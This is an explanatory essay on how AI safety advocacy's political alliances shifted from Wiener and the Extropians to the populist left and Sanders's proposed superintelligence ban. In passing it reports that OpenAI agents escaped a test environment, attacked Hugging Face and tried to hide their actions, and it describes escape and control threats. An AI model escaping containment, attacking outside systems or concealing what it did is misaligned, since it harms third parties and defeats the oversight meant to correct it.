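# AI safety advocacy and left-wing politics, and the charge of "generic anti-big-tech" activism

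## How AI safety's political ties changed from the 1940s to 2026

AI safety advocacy is campaigning, lobbying and public argument that aims to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Its main concern is existential risk, or x-risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People with this concern have included trade union supporters, anarcho-capitalists, large Democratic donors and many who refused to discuss party politics. After a march in London in February 2026, one complaint was that AI risk protests had become "generic lefty anti-big-tech" events. Twenty-five years earlier, critics would more likely have complained that the subject belonged to libertarians.

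### The groups and the labels

The rationalist community consists of the people around the forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and it supplies much of AI safety's money and staff. The two overlap heavily. The AI ethics camp is a separate group of researchers and campaigners who focus on present harms such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and corporate power.

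Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, a newsletter article from November 2025, describes PauseAI as a network of local organisations that wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems and keeps its protests legal. Stop AI, which split from PauseAI, blocks office doors. Stop AI grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could match people at most intellectual work.

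"The left" here means political movements, from social democratic to socialist, that seek to curb private economic power, and "progressive" means the American form of the left, in and around the Democratic Party. Populism is politics that sets ordinary people against a powerful elite. Anti-big-tech activism is campaigning against large technology companies over monopoly, privacy, labour, children's safety or the environment. Both have left-wing and right-wing forms.

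### Early critics: the machine and its owners

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He distrusted what powerful institutions wanted to do with his work. In an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly, Wiener (1947) refused a request for information about controlled missiles. Two years later, he also refused to advise a large industrial corporation that had asked him whether it should go into automatic control mechanisms.

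This time Wiener also wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union, in a letter of 13 August 1949 that circulates as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949). He explained that he would have told the company to build a cheap, small, fast computer, feed it readings from instruments, and let it drive the machinery. That would lead to "the factory without employees". He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war drew workers away. His own refusal would only delay this, because somebody else would soon give the industrialists the same advice. So he proposed that the union either enter the business itself and keep the profits for labour or try to suppress the idea altogether, and he promised to support either course.

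Wiener thought disaster would follow from putting such machines "in the hands of the present industrial set-up". This is recognisably a left-wing argument, because it implies that the same machines might be fine under other owners.

Eleven years later, Wiener published a different kind of warning. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which appeared in Science on 6 May 1960, attacked the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that its makers did not put in. Draughts programs already learned from past games, and after ten to twenty hours of practice they could beat the people who had programmed them. If a learning machine ran something important, it would work faster than its operators could follow, so they might not understand what it was doing until it had finished. It would also pursue the target they gave it, which might differ from the one they had in mind. A bottle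 factory run for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from a war game with the wrong rules could win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". AI safety researchers call this the alignment problem and still state it in much the same way.

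Wiener worried about both the machines' owners and the machines' goals. His successors in AI safety mostly kept the worry about goals. One example is *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a research post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on x-risk. The post notes how closely his runaway machines resemble MIRI's own concern, but finds his forecast about jobs naive because standard economics expects displaced workers to find other work. A commenter replied that Wiener had meant machines that could replace an average mind, which nobody had yet built, so his forecast remained untested. Wiener could not get union officials to take the matter seriously, and no joint plan came of it.

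Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, disliked the idea that machines could think. In 1966 he released ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a therapist, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* traces his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* to reactions like hers. He argued that computers had no wisdom and that people should not give them tasks that needed it.

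Weizenbaum was a refugee from Nazi Germany. He told ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, an interview for MIT's student newspaper, that the civil rights struggle and the Vietnam War had made it impossible for him to sit by as German academics had under Hitler. He called the computer "a fundamentally conservative force", citing a system he had helped to design for the Bank of America. Banks might have had to decentralise as the number of cheques grew, he said, but the computer let them stay as they were. Late in life he talked in openly Marxist terms about resisting global capitalism.

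In 1985, Weizenbaum's greatest worry was that his students would not live to be as old as he was. He feared extinction from nuclear missiles, which governments ordered and computers guided, so he was more a forerunner of the AI ethics camp than of the people who fear a machine with aims of its own.

The Outline's *Remembering the ’70s activist group that tried to save us* dates one anti-war network of computer workers, Computer People for Peace, to New York in 1969. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) lasted much longer. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) draws on its archives and interviews with seven of its leading figures. CPSR began in 1981 as a mailing list about nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. It took its name at a meeting in summer 1982 and registered as a non-profit early in 1983. Its members opposed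 military funding for artificial intelligence and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for automatic defences against Soviet missiles.

CPSR's members disagreed about whether to call the weapons wrong or to point out, as experts, that the software was likely to contain errors. In the early years they relied mainly on the technical argument. They also kept some distance from the local labour movement. In Silicon Valley's chip factories, immigrant women worked with toxic chemicals, and employers fired those who tried to organise unions. CPSR's members were white-collar researchers who presented their refusal of military work as a matter of conscience. Finn and DuPont think this spared them the retaliation that the factory organisers faced.

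When the Cold War wound down, CPSR lost its main subject and nearly ran out of money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, gave it funds, and CPSR turned to privacy, electronic voting and community broadband. In its closing statement, on the Public Sphere Project's page *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, CPSR wrote warmly of a "big tent". Finn and DuPont give a less favourable account, in which peace activists who had doubted technology became lobbyists who believed in it. CPSR dissolved in May 2013, according to Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records*. By then, other people with quite different politics had been running organisations on AI risk for more than a decade.

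### The libertarian mailing lists

In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on. In 1970 he proposed an association to discuss the safeguards. Nothing of the kind appeared until the subject attracted transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and the present range of intelligence.

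Two forerunners of transhumanism in the 1920s, the scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, were Marxists, but in California in the 1990s the movement was strongly libertarian. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), two graduate students, Max More and T. O. Morrow, started the journal Extropy in 1988, an email list in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. One of their principles was "spontaneous order", which meant roughly that free markets encourage creativity and states stifle it. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper The Observer, described Extropians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. Hughes reports that in a poll of the email list in early 2002, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Hughes had a stake in this description because he was on the left of the transhumanist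 movement and was arguing for a more democratic version of it, but the Extropians' own reading lists support his account.

Most Extropians were not worried about catastrophe. According to Hughes, they treated the dangers of new technology as fixable, or as acceptable given the rewards. In 2001 they announced a political coalition to fight opponents of technology, among whom they listed Greenpeace and the Green party.

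Two participants, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to worry a great deal. More himself names both as participants in the comments of the newsletter Roots of Progress, and *A double feature on the Extropians* lists them as prominent members. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, organised the World Transhumanist Association in 1997 to make room for more political variety. He later ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed on 16 April 2024 after nineteen years (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*).

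Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, to speed up AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places its change of focus to existential risk in 2005. Yudkowsky changed his mind because he no longer believed that a very intelligent machine would arrive at human morality by itself, a technical point that had nothing to do with capitalism or the state.

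From 2006 the investor Peter Thiel, a libertarian who later funded a committee backing the Republican presidential candidate Ron Paul, paid for the institute's annual Singularity Summit. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts the Thiel Foundation's total gifts at $1,627,000. The gifts place the early institute in a libertarian donor's circle, but they are not evidence that Thiel steered its research. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as the period when AI safety organisations began, with close connections to transhumanism. The labour and peace movements of the previous generation played no comparable part.

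### A norm against party politics

On 18 February 2007 Yudkowsky published an essay called "Politics is the Mind-Killer" on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, an economist and another former Extropian. The essay moved to LessWrong after that site opened two years later. Yudkowsky argued that people evolved to come to politics ready to fight, because ending up on the losing side of a political quarrel could be fatal in a small band of early humans. They treat arguments as soldiers. Once they have picked a side, they feel bound to back every argument for it, and doubting one feels like treason.

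Yudkowsky concluded from this only that writers who want to teach clear thinking should avoid examples from current party politics when they can. He said explicitly that he was not asking for an apolitical blog. The custom on LessWrong became stricter than his advice, and people cited the title to close discussions down. This custom let a socialist and an anarcho-capitalist work on the same problem about machine goals without first settling their other disagreements. It probably also left the community with too little practice in discussing politics by the time AI became a political issue.

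In September 2014, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was then called Slate Star Codex, gave the community's politics a name, the Grey Tribe. He wrote that America has a Blue Tribe and a Red Tribe, which differ in food, religion and manners as much as in votes, and a smaller Grey Tribe of libertarian-leaning, atheist, internet-minded people who irritate both. Near the end of the post, he conceded that he had enjoyed criticising the Blue Tribe and that this suggested he was really a Grey.

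The hardest dispute of those years concerned neoreaction, an online movement against democracy and equality. It grew around a blog that the programmer Curtis Yarvin began in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin had commented on Overcoming Bias, and Michael Anissimov, once the Singularity Institute's media director, became a neoreactionary blogger. Evans (2023) traces rationalism, effective altruism and cryptocurrency to the 1990s mailing list in *Extropia's Children Redux*, and counts neoreactionary thought among the darker results.

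Leading rationalists rejected the association with neoreaction. Alexander published a long rebuttal, the "Anti-Reactionary FAQ", in October 2013, and Yudkowsky disowned the neoreactionaries at about the same time. Critics answered that a forum willing to hear out any argument had given neoreactionaries an audience they would have found in few other places. The New York Times revived the issue in February 2021 with an article on Alexander's blog, which he said misrepresented him. The record supports the narrower conclusion that neoreactionaries were a small and noisy presence, and that the community's best-known writers argued with them in public but did not expel them.

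### Effective altruism and a different kind of donor

Effective altruism began in Oxford, where in 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched a pledge to give to effective charities. Its first cause was global poverty. Many of its members turned to AI after Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They relied mostly on an expected-value argument that, because extinction would cut off all future generations, even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal.

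The field's funding also changed. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. At the end of April 2026, MIRI's donor list showed $15,925,143 from Open Philanthropy, nearly ten times Thiel's total, and classed the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists both among the largest donors in the institute's history. Moskovitz had pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Donald Trump. Within about a decade, the field's leading patron had changed from Thiel, a right-wing libertarian, to Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor, although the research Moskovitz funded had no more to do with party politics than earlier work had.

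Sam Bankman-Fried, another EA donor and the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed a super PAC in 2022. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot legally coordinate with candidates. His spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Oregon and lost. FTX collapsed that November amid fraud, leaving the EA movement poorer and much warier of publicity.

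Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, divides the joint history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the ideas. In the second, they mobilised, with new foundations, books and laboratories. The third began when their actions started to matter nationally and internationally, and Ngo counts the FTX collapse, the launch of ChatGPT and the open letters on AI among its events. He warns that while a failed start-up mostly hurts itself, a movement that shapes regulation can do enormous damage while believing it is helping, as he thinks environmentalists did by opposing nuclear power. His scheme also fits the movement's political history fairly well, because hardly anyone outside it had a reason to ask which political side its members were on until the third wave.

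### The pause letter and the reply

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

The ethics camp responded on 31 March. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written the "stochastic parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, accused the letter's backers of hyping imaginary powerful minds. They wrote that the real harm came from people and companies already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They did want regulation that would force companies to be open and accountable.

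In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue that the AI safety and AI ethics camps disagree mainly about a question of fact. AI safety people think that somebody will eventually be able to build agents that humans cannot control, while ethics people think this so unlikely, for the foreseeable future, that it deserves little attention. Most of their quarrels about urgency and money follow from this disagreement. The camps also differ in their values. The safety camp tends to count everyone's interests together, including those of future people, while the ethics camp gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

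That second difference gave the split its political character. Concern for the worst off and suspicion of companies that profit from them are familiar themes on the left, and to people with that outlook, a letter signed by Musk looked like another distraction by the powerful. Yet Bristow and colleagues also find that both camps think technology companies seldom take their responsibilities seriously, and that they back many of the same policies. This agreement made an alliance possible in 2023, but too few people on either side trusted the other enough to try it.

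Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, took up the letter's demand and founded PauseAI the same year. Its leaders in the United States and Britain, Holly Elmore and Joseph Miller, both came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, and Elmore had been an animal welfare activist. PauseAI's first protests were small. The established organisations still worked mainly with ministers, congressional staff and the AI companies, and this work helped to bring about an international AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023.

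### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and protect employees who reported dangers. If a developer's negligence led to a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, the state's attorney general could sue. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill.

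The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, but over the summer Democrats became divided over it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned but ill-informed. Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and six other Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it if it reached him. They feared that it would hurt open-source software and drive companies away. They also objected, as the ethics camp did, that it dealt with speculative dangers while neglecting present ones. Khanna is a progressive, so the split was not simply between the party's left and its centre.

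Both coalitions crossed party lines. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders had just endorsed Trump, opposed the bill, as did Pelosi. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, and so did Musk, who had also endorsed Trump. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of what they did, and could give the public a false sense of security.

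AI safety advocates learned from this that a handful of senior Democrats and a well-funded industry could stop a bill they had written narrowly, even though it had a well-placed sponsor and had won large majorities. They had also gained a union's support without much effort to court the left.

### From private lobbying to public campaigns

In 2025, advocates who had relied on access to officials in Washington also had less of it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office that January, and in February Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Some advocates had already changed course for other reasons. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put public communication and policy ahead of research because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. In September 2025, Yudkowsky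 and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Yudkowsky, who had earlier warned bloggers off party politics, was now asking voters to press their governments for an international halt.

The campaigning groups used very different tactics. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, runs advertisements and visits legislators but holds no demonstrations. Its most notable success, according to Transformer, is its list of British parliamentarians who have signed a statement on extinction risk. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because, by PauseAI's account, PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law. Police arrested three Stop AI protesters in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and in September Reichstadter joined a hunger strike outside AI companies.

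The new activists directed much of their anger at their own side. A Stop AI protester stormed the stage at an effective altruism conference, and ControlAI published a long criticism of Open Philanthropy. One of Stop AI's most prominent supporters was the philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce left-wing critic of effective altruism. In November 2025, Stop AI said that a senior member had renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague, and that it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI's American branch replied that it had never worked with Stop AI. Transformer, which reported all this, discloses that it receives most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, one of the activists' targets, though its account draws largely on the groups' own statements.

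Before these campaigns took to the streets, local opposition to data centres, much of it environmental, had grown sharply in the second quarter of 2025. To a passer-by, a protest about water and electricity could look like one about extinction, and PauseAI disliked the resemblance. Its supporters complained when Transformer's guide seemed to call them anti-AI, and pointed out that many of them worked in AI or loved gadgets. The protesters still wanted the transhumanist future the Extropians had promised, and thought the companies were about to wreck it.

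Thiel, who had once helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, had come to oppose AI safety advocacy. In private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he described this century's Antichrist as someone who wants to stop science and gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples, according to recordings that The Washington Post obtained.

The right was not united behind him. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed it. In September 2026 NPR published *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions. Its illustration showed Bannon alongside Gebru, the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton,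 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. The guide treats the debate as a contest among many ideologies rather than between two sides.

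## The case for AI safety as a fight against corporate power

Some people on the left accept that AI could kill everyone, and they see this as the worst case of large companies making money from dangers that other people have to live with, which they have long opposed. *The AI Factions*, Gage's guide to American AI politics, calls this group the AI Populists. They start by asking "who has power?", while the other factions start from a view about what AI is.

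Their case for treating AI safety as a left-wing cause has four premises:

1. AI companies keep most of the gains from building more powerful systems, while everyone bears the risk.
2. Competition and lobbying stop the companies from restraining themselves.
3. Only checks from outside, such as laws, unions and public ownership, can therefore keep the risk at a level the public would accept.
4. The labour movement and the populist left know how to win such checks.

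Many on the left doubt that AI is powerful enough to threaten anyone's survival, but the argument holds if there is even a modest chance that it is.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a deal. For example, a factory can save money by poisoning a river, which harms the people downstream.

An example with invented figures shows how far a company's interest could diverge from everyone else's. A firm can build an AI system that will earn it $1 trillion if nothing goes wrong. If the system causes a disaster, society loses $100 trillion, but the firm's owners lose at most $1 trillion, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth.

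If p is the probability of disaster, the firm's expected gain in trillions of dollars is (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1, or 1 − 2p, so it breaks even when p is 50%. Society's expected gain is (1 − p) × 1 − p × 100, or 1 − 101p, so it breaks even when p is about 1%. At a 10% chance of disaster, the firm expects to gain $0.8 trillion and society expects to lose $9.1 trillion. When p is between about 1% and 50%, the firm has a financial reason to go ahead with something that society should refuse.

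The example leaves out the benefits to customers. If society stood to gain $10 trillion, its break-even point would rise to about 9%, which is still far below the firm's. The example also leaves out that an extinction would kill the owners too, so they have more to lose than money.

Competition weakens that personal reason for caution. Suppose that a rival is certain to build the same system with the same risk, and that a disaster would wipe out the owners' trillion whoever caused it. Staying out would then give up the possible profit without protecting them, so building is the better bet at any probability of disaster below 100%.

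The usual remedy for an externality is to make the company pay for the damage. But no company could pay $100 trillion in damages, and no courts would exist after human extinction. People who make this argument therefore want controls that apply before an AI system is built.

### Why the companies do not slow down by themselves

The companies' own staff have provided some of the best evidence for the premise about competition. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, later resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine International Viewpoint, reports that 1,300 researchers and employees then signed a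 letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. They probably sought the government's help because they thought their employers could not slow down alone.

*AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in Jacobin, another socialist magazine, reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. In the illustrative example, that is ten times the risk society should accept but well within what the firm would accept.

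The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. Gage lists the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes most AI regulation. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, put the network's campaign against candidates who would regulate the industry at $140 million. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the industry leaders asking for more government oversight, so the company's own position may be unclear to voters.

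Safety and populist groups spent more through super PACs than the industry's side did, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage's totals up to 6 November 2026. Those figures exclude ordinary lobbying, where companies have permanent staff and long-standing contacts, but they still suggest that money alone will not decide whether outside checks on the industry can pass.

### The corporation as a runaway machine

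An older argument holds that corporations are already misaligned optimisers, meaning systems that pursue a measurable target at the expense of what people want. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known version in an essay for BuzzFeed News in December 2017. He started from Elon Musk's story of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies already behaved this way, pursuing growth without asking whether it was worth the damage. He thought their founders feared such a machine because they were imagining something like themselves.

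One attraction of this comparison for the left is that, if companies are a kind of runaway machine, society has been working on the control problem for a couple of centuries. Competition law, labour law and strikes are some of the results.

Chiang meant the comparison as a reason to worry less about superintelligence and more about capitalism, but it only weakly supports that conclusion. Even if he was right about why executives fear a runaway machine, their psychology is not evidence of whether such a machine would be dangerous.

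Companies also differ from AI systems in ways that weaken the comparison. A company is made of people, who sleep, argue, leak documents and sometimes resign, as Coxon did. People have to make and carry out its plans, so somebody inside usually understands them. It cannot copy itself overnight, and a court can fine it or break it up. An AI system more capable than its overseers might have none of these limits. Laws and strikes control companies largely by acting on the people inside them, so they are a good model for controlling AI companies but not for controlling an AI that has escaped.

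The two problems meet when a company replaces its staff with AI, because it also removes the people who could refuse an order or warn the public. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, often points out that robots do not form unions. He is talking about wages, but the remark also applies to control.

### A shared battle

Around the time the AI safety and AI ethics camps quarrelled over the pause letter of March 2023, a writer argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that they were fighting a shared battle. The writer thought both camps were mistaken about what mattered politically. Whether AI was a "stochastic parrot" or close to superintelligence, the harm came from a few companies that could make decisions for everyone else without oversight, and those companies would have to change.

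The author therefore proposed a broad coalition to slow or halt research, reduce the hype and subject the companies to public scrutiny. Ethics campaigners would bring their earlier understanding of corporate power and their greater skill at countering hype, while safety campaigners would bring urgency and a habit of trying to stop dangers at their source. The coalition would need to restrict research as well as products, because a dangerous system might do harm before anyone sold it.

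The weak point in this argument is that a shared opponent does not imply a shared remedy. If AI only parrots its training data, the sensible response to a biased hiring program is to test it and compensate the people it rejected, and halting research would be excessive. If AI is close to superintelligence, testing hiring programs does very little to reduce the danger. The author replied that talk of superintelligence gives the companies cover and power even if the technology is feeble, so both camps have reason to oppose the race to build it. That shared reason is enough for many joint campaigns, and Bristow and colleagues found that the camps already backed many of the same policies. But it doesn't settle which demands the coalition should give up first in a negotiation.

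The essay also used history to support the left's claim to know how to win. Governments had curbed colonial trading companies and American trusts, and fairly small coalitions had held back solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. But few investors stood to profit from solar geoengineering, so it is an easier case than AI. The author also counted restrictions on nuclear power as a success, which Richard Ngo would dispute.

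Jacobin calls for a "pincer movement" of labour power and state regulation. Unions have members, money and the ability to stop work, which PauseAI lacks. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and construction workers earn good wages building data centres. Jacobin warns the left against treating them as class traitors.

### The claim that AI's boosters chose the right

Around the beginning of 2025, a short post on the same forum made a more fatalistic argument. Its author found it hard to reconcile effective altruists' belief that AI would change nearly every part of society with their belief that careful wording could keep it out of party politics. The author argued that because AI's promoters had already sided with the political right, opposition would settle on the left, with its suspicion of big business and support for regulation. If effective altruists did not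 join, a left-wing movement against AI would grow without them.

Readers who replied were less sure. One thought that Trump's technology donors did not control the right, citing their row with his supporters over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers. Another expected organised labour, "whether left or right", to become the natural home for the cause once AI started to put people out of work.

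The prediction partly came true. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Trump sided with the industry.

But both the boosters and their opponents were politically divided. Leading the Future has separate vehicles for supporting Democrats and Republicans. International Viewpoint puts Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk on the side of slowing or regulating AI, alongside Sanders and Steve Bannon. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies complains that Trump's main AI adviser represents Big Tech, whose interests conflict with those of Trump's voters.

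Associating AI safety with the left might also drive these conservatives away, but garrison (2026) doubts this in the LessWrong post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*. When an issue is already popular, garrison argues, a partisan champion gains from it and does it little harm. For example, many right-wing social media users approvingly shared Sanders's criticism of Flock cameras, which record passing cars, while making clear that they could not stand him. This is an anecdote, and Republican legislators may behave differently.

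### Advice from Mamdani's campaign manager

Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, was elected mayor of New York in November 2025. A year later, the manager of his general election campaign made the populist left's case on LessWrong in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026). The writer had also worked at GiveDirectly, a charity popular with effective altruists, and was by then advising Guardrails Alliance, which Blavity describes as a super PAC backed by technology workers and led by progressive organisers.

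The post describes AI safety as a campaign to put significant checks on corporate power. Any rule that meaningfully lowers the chance of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also lower AI companies' profits, so advocates should not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to help with substantial checks. themayadecline thinks Anthropic's reputation as the responsible company may be branding, and cites a weak bill the company circulated and its later stock market listing.

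The warning about profits is hard to dispute, since a pause would stop companies from making the product they hope to sell. Anthropic's record is less clear-cut than the post implies, since the company came to support California's SB 1047 while OpenAI opposed it. A company can help advocates pass a moderate bill and still fight hard against a ban.

themayadecline also wants safety advocates to support laws on other harms. When AI systems deny people health benefits, replace workers without compensation or enter schools as chatbots, they leave society less able to withstand a catastrophe. Laws against these things would cut into profits too, and the fight will last for decades, so the writer sees them as parts of one campaign.

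Jeff Hauser, who writes for the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, puts a similar demand more sharply in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026). He compares the situation to cancer, where patients accept chemotherapy even though they lose hair, muscle and white blood cells. He argues that people who really expect AI to kill everyone should likewise accept policies they would otherwise dislike.

Hauser's chemotherapy comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who fears extinction but will not accept an unwelcome regulation. But patients accept the side effects of chemotherapy because it attacks the cancer, so the comparison works only for policies that reduce the danger. It also applies to the left, since a socialist who believes in the risk should be willing to share a platform with Bannon or take a billionaire's money.

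### Bernie Sanders and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders came to AI through economic concerns. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, an opinion piece for Fox News, he argues that employers will replace workers if machines can cut their labour costs by 80 to 90%. He compares the industry's promises to those made for the trade deals of the 1990s, which he blames for closing thousands of American factories. His demands include protection for children and privacy, and a shorter working week with no loss of pay. The possibility that machines might escape human control comes last, although he adds that it is "certainly not least".

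Hayward (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle*, noticed that Sanders had begun to attack "AI oligarchs" where he used to attack "oligarchs", and judged them to be promising political targets. Sanders has done more than add extinction to an old speech. His Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, raises the fear that AI could replace humans in control of the planet in its first paragraph. He also sees this danger and the power of the oligarchs as having the same source. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes him objecting that "a handful of billionaires" could transform humanity without democratic consent.

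On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, set out these main provisions:

- **A permanent ban.** No person or entity could develop or deploy superintelligence. The term covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
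- **A temporary pause.** Advanced AI development would stop until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place.
- **A new cabinet-level agency.** It would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their lives, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- **Penalties.** Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.
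- **Foreign policy.** The United States would seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

The definition includes AI that only matches people, so the ban would cover what most researchers call AGI as well as machines far beyond human ability. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This might cover some existing systems, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done during the Hugging Face attack. Casar said that the pause would not apply to all AI, and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs.

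Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

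The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Sanders returned to it on 1 December in a Senate speech in which he called AI a national emergency. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that he conceded the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". In *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Gioino (2026) expects him to try again in January with a Senate majority behind him.

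### What would remain without the profit motive

A state-run or nonprofit laboratory would still face the alignment problem, because training can give a system goals that nobody intended. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Sanders has warned of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, but the Soviet state, not a private company, owned the Chernobyl reactor.

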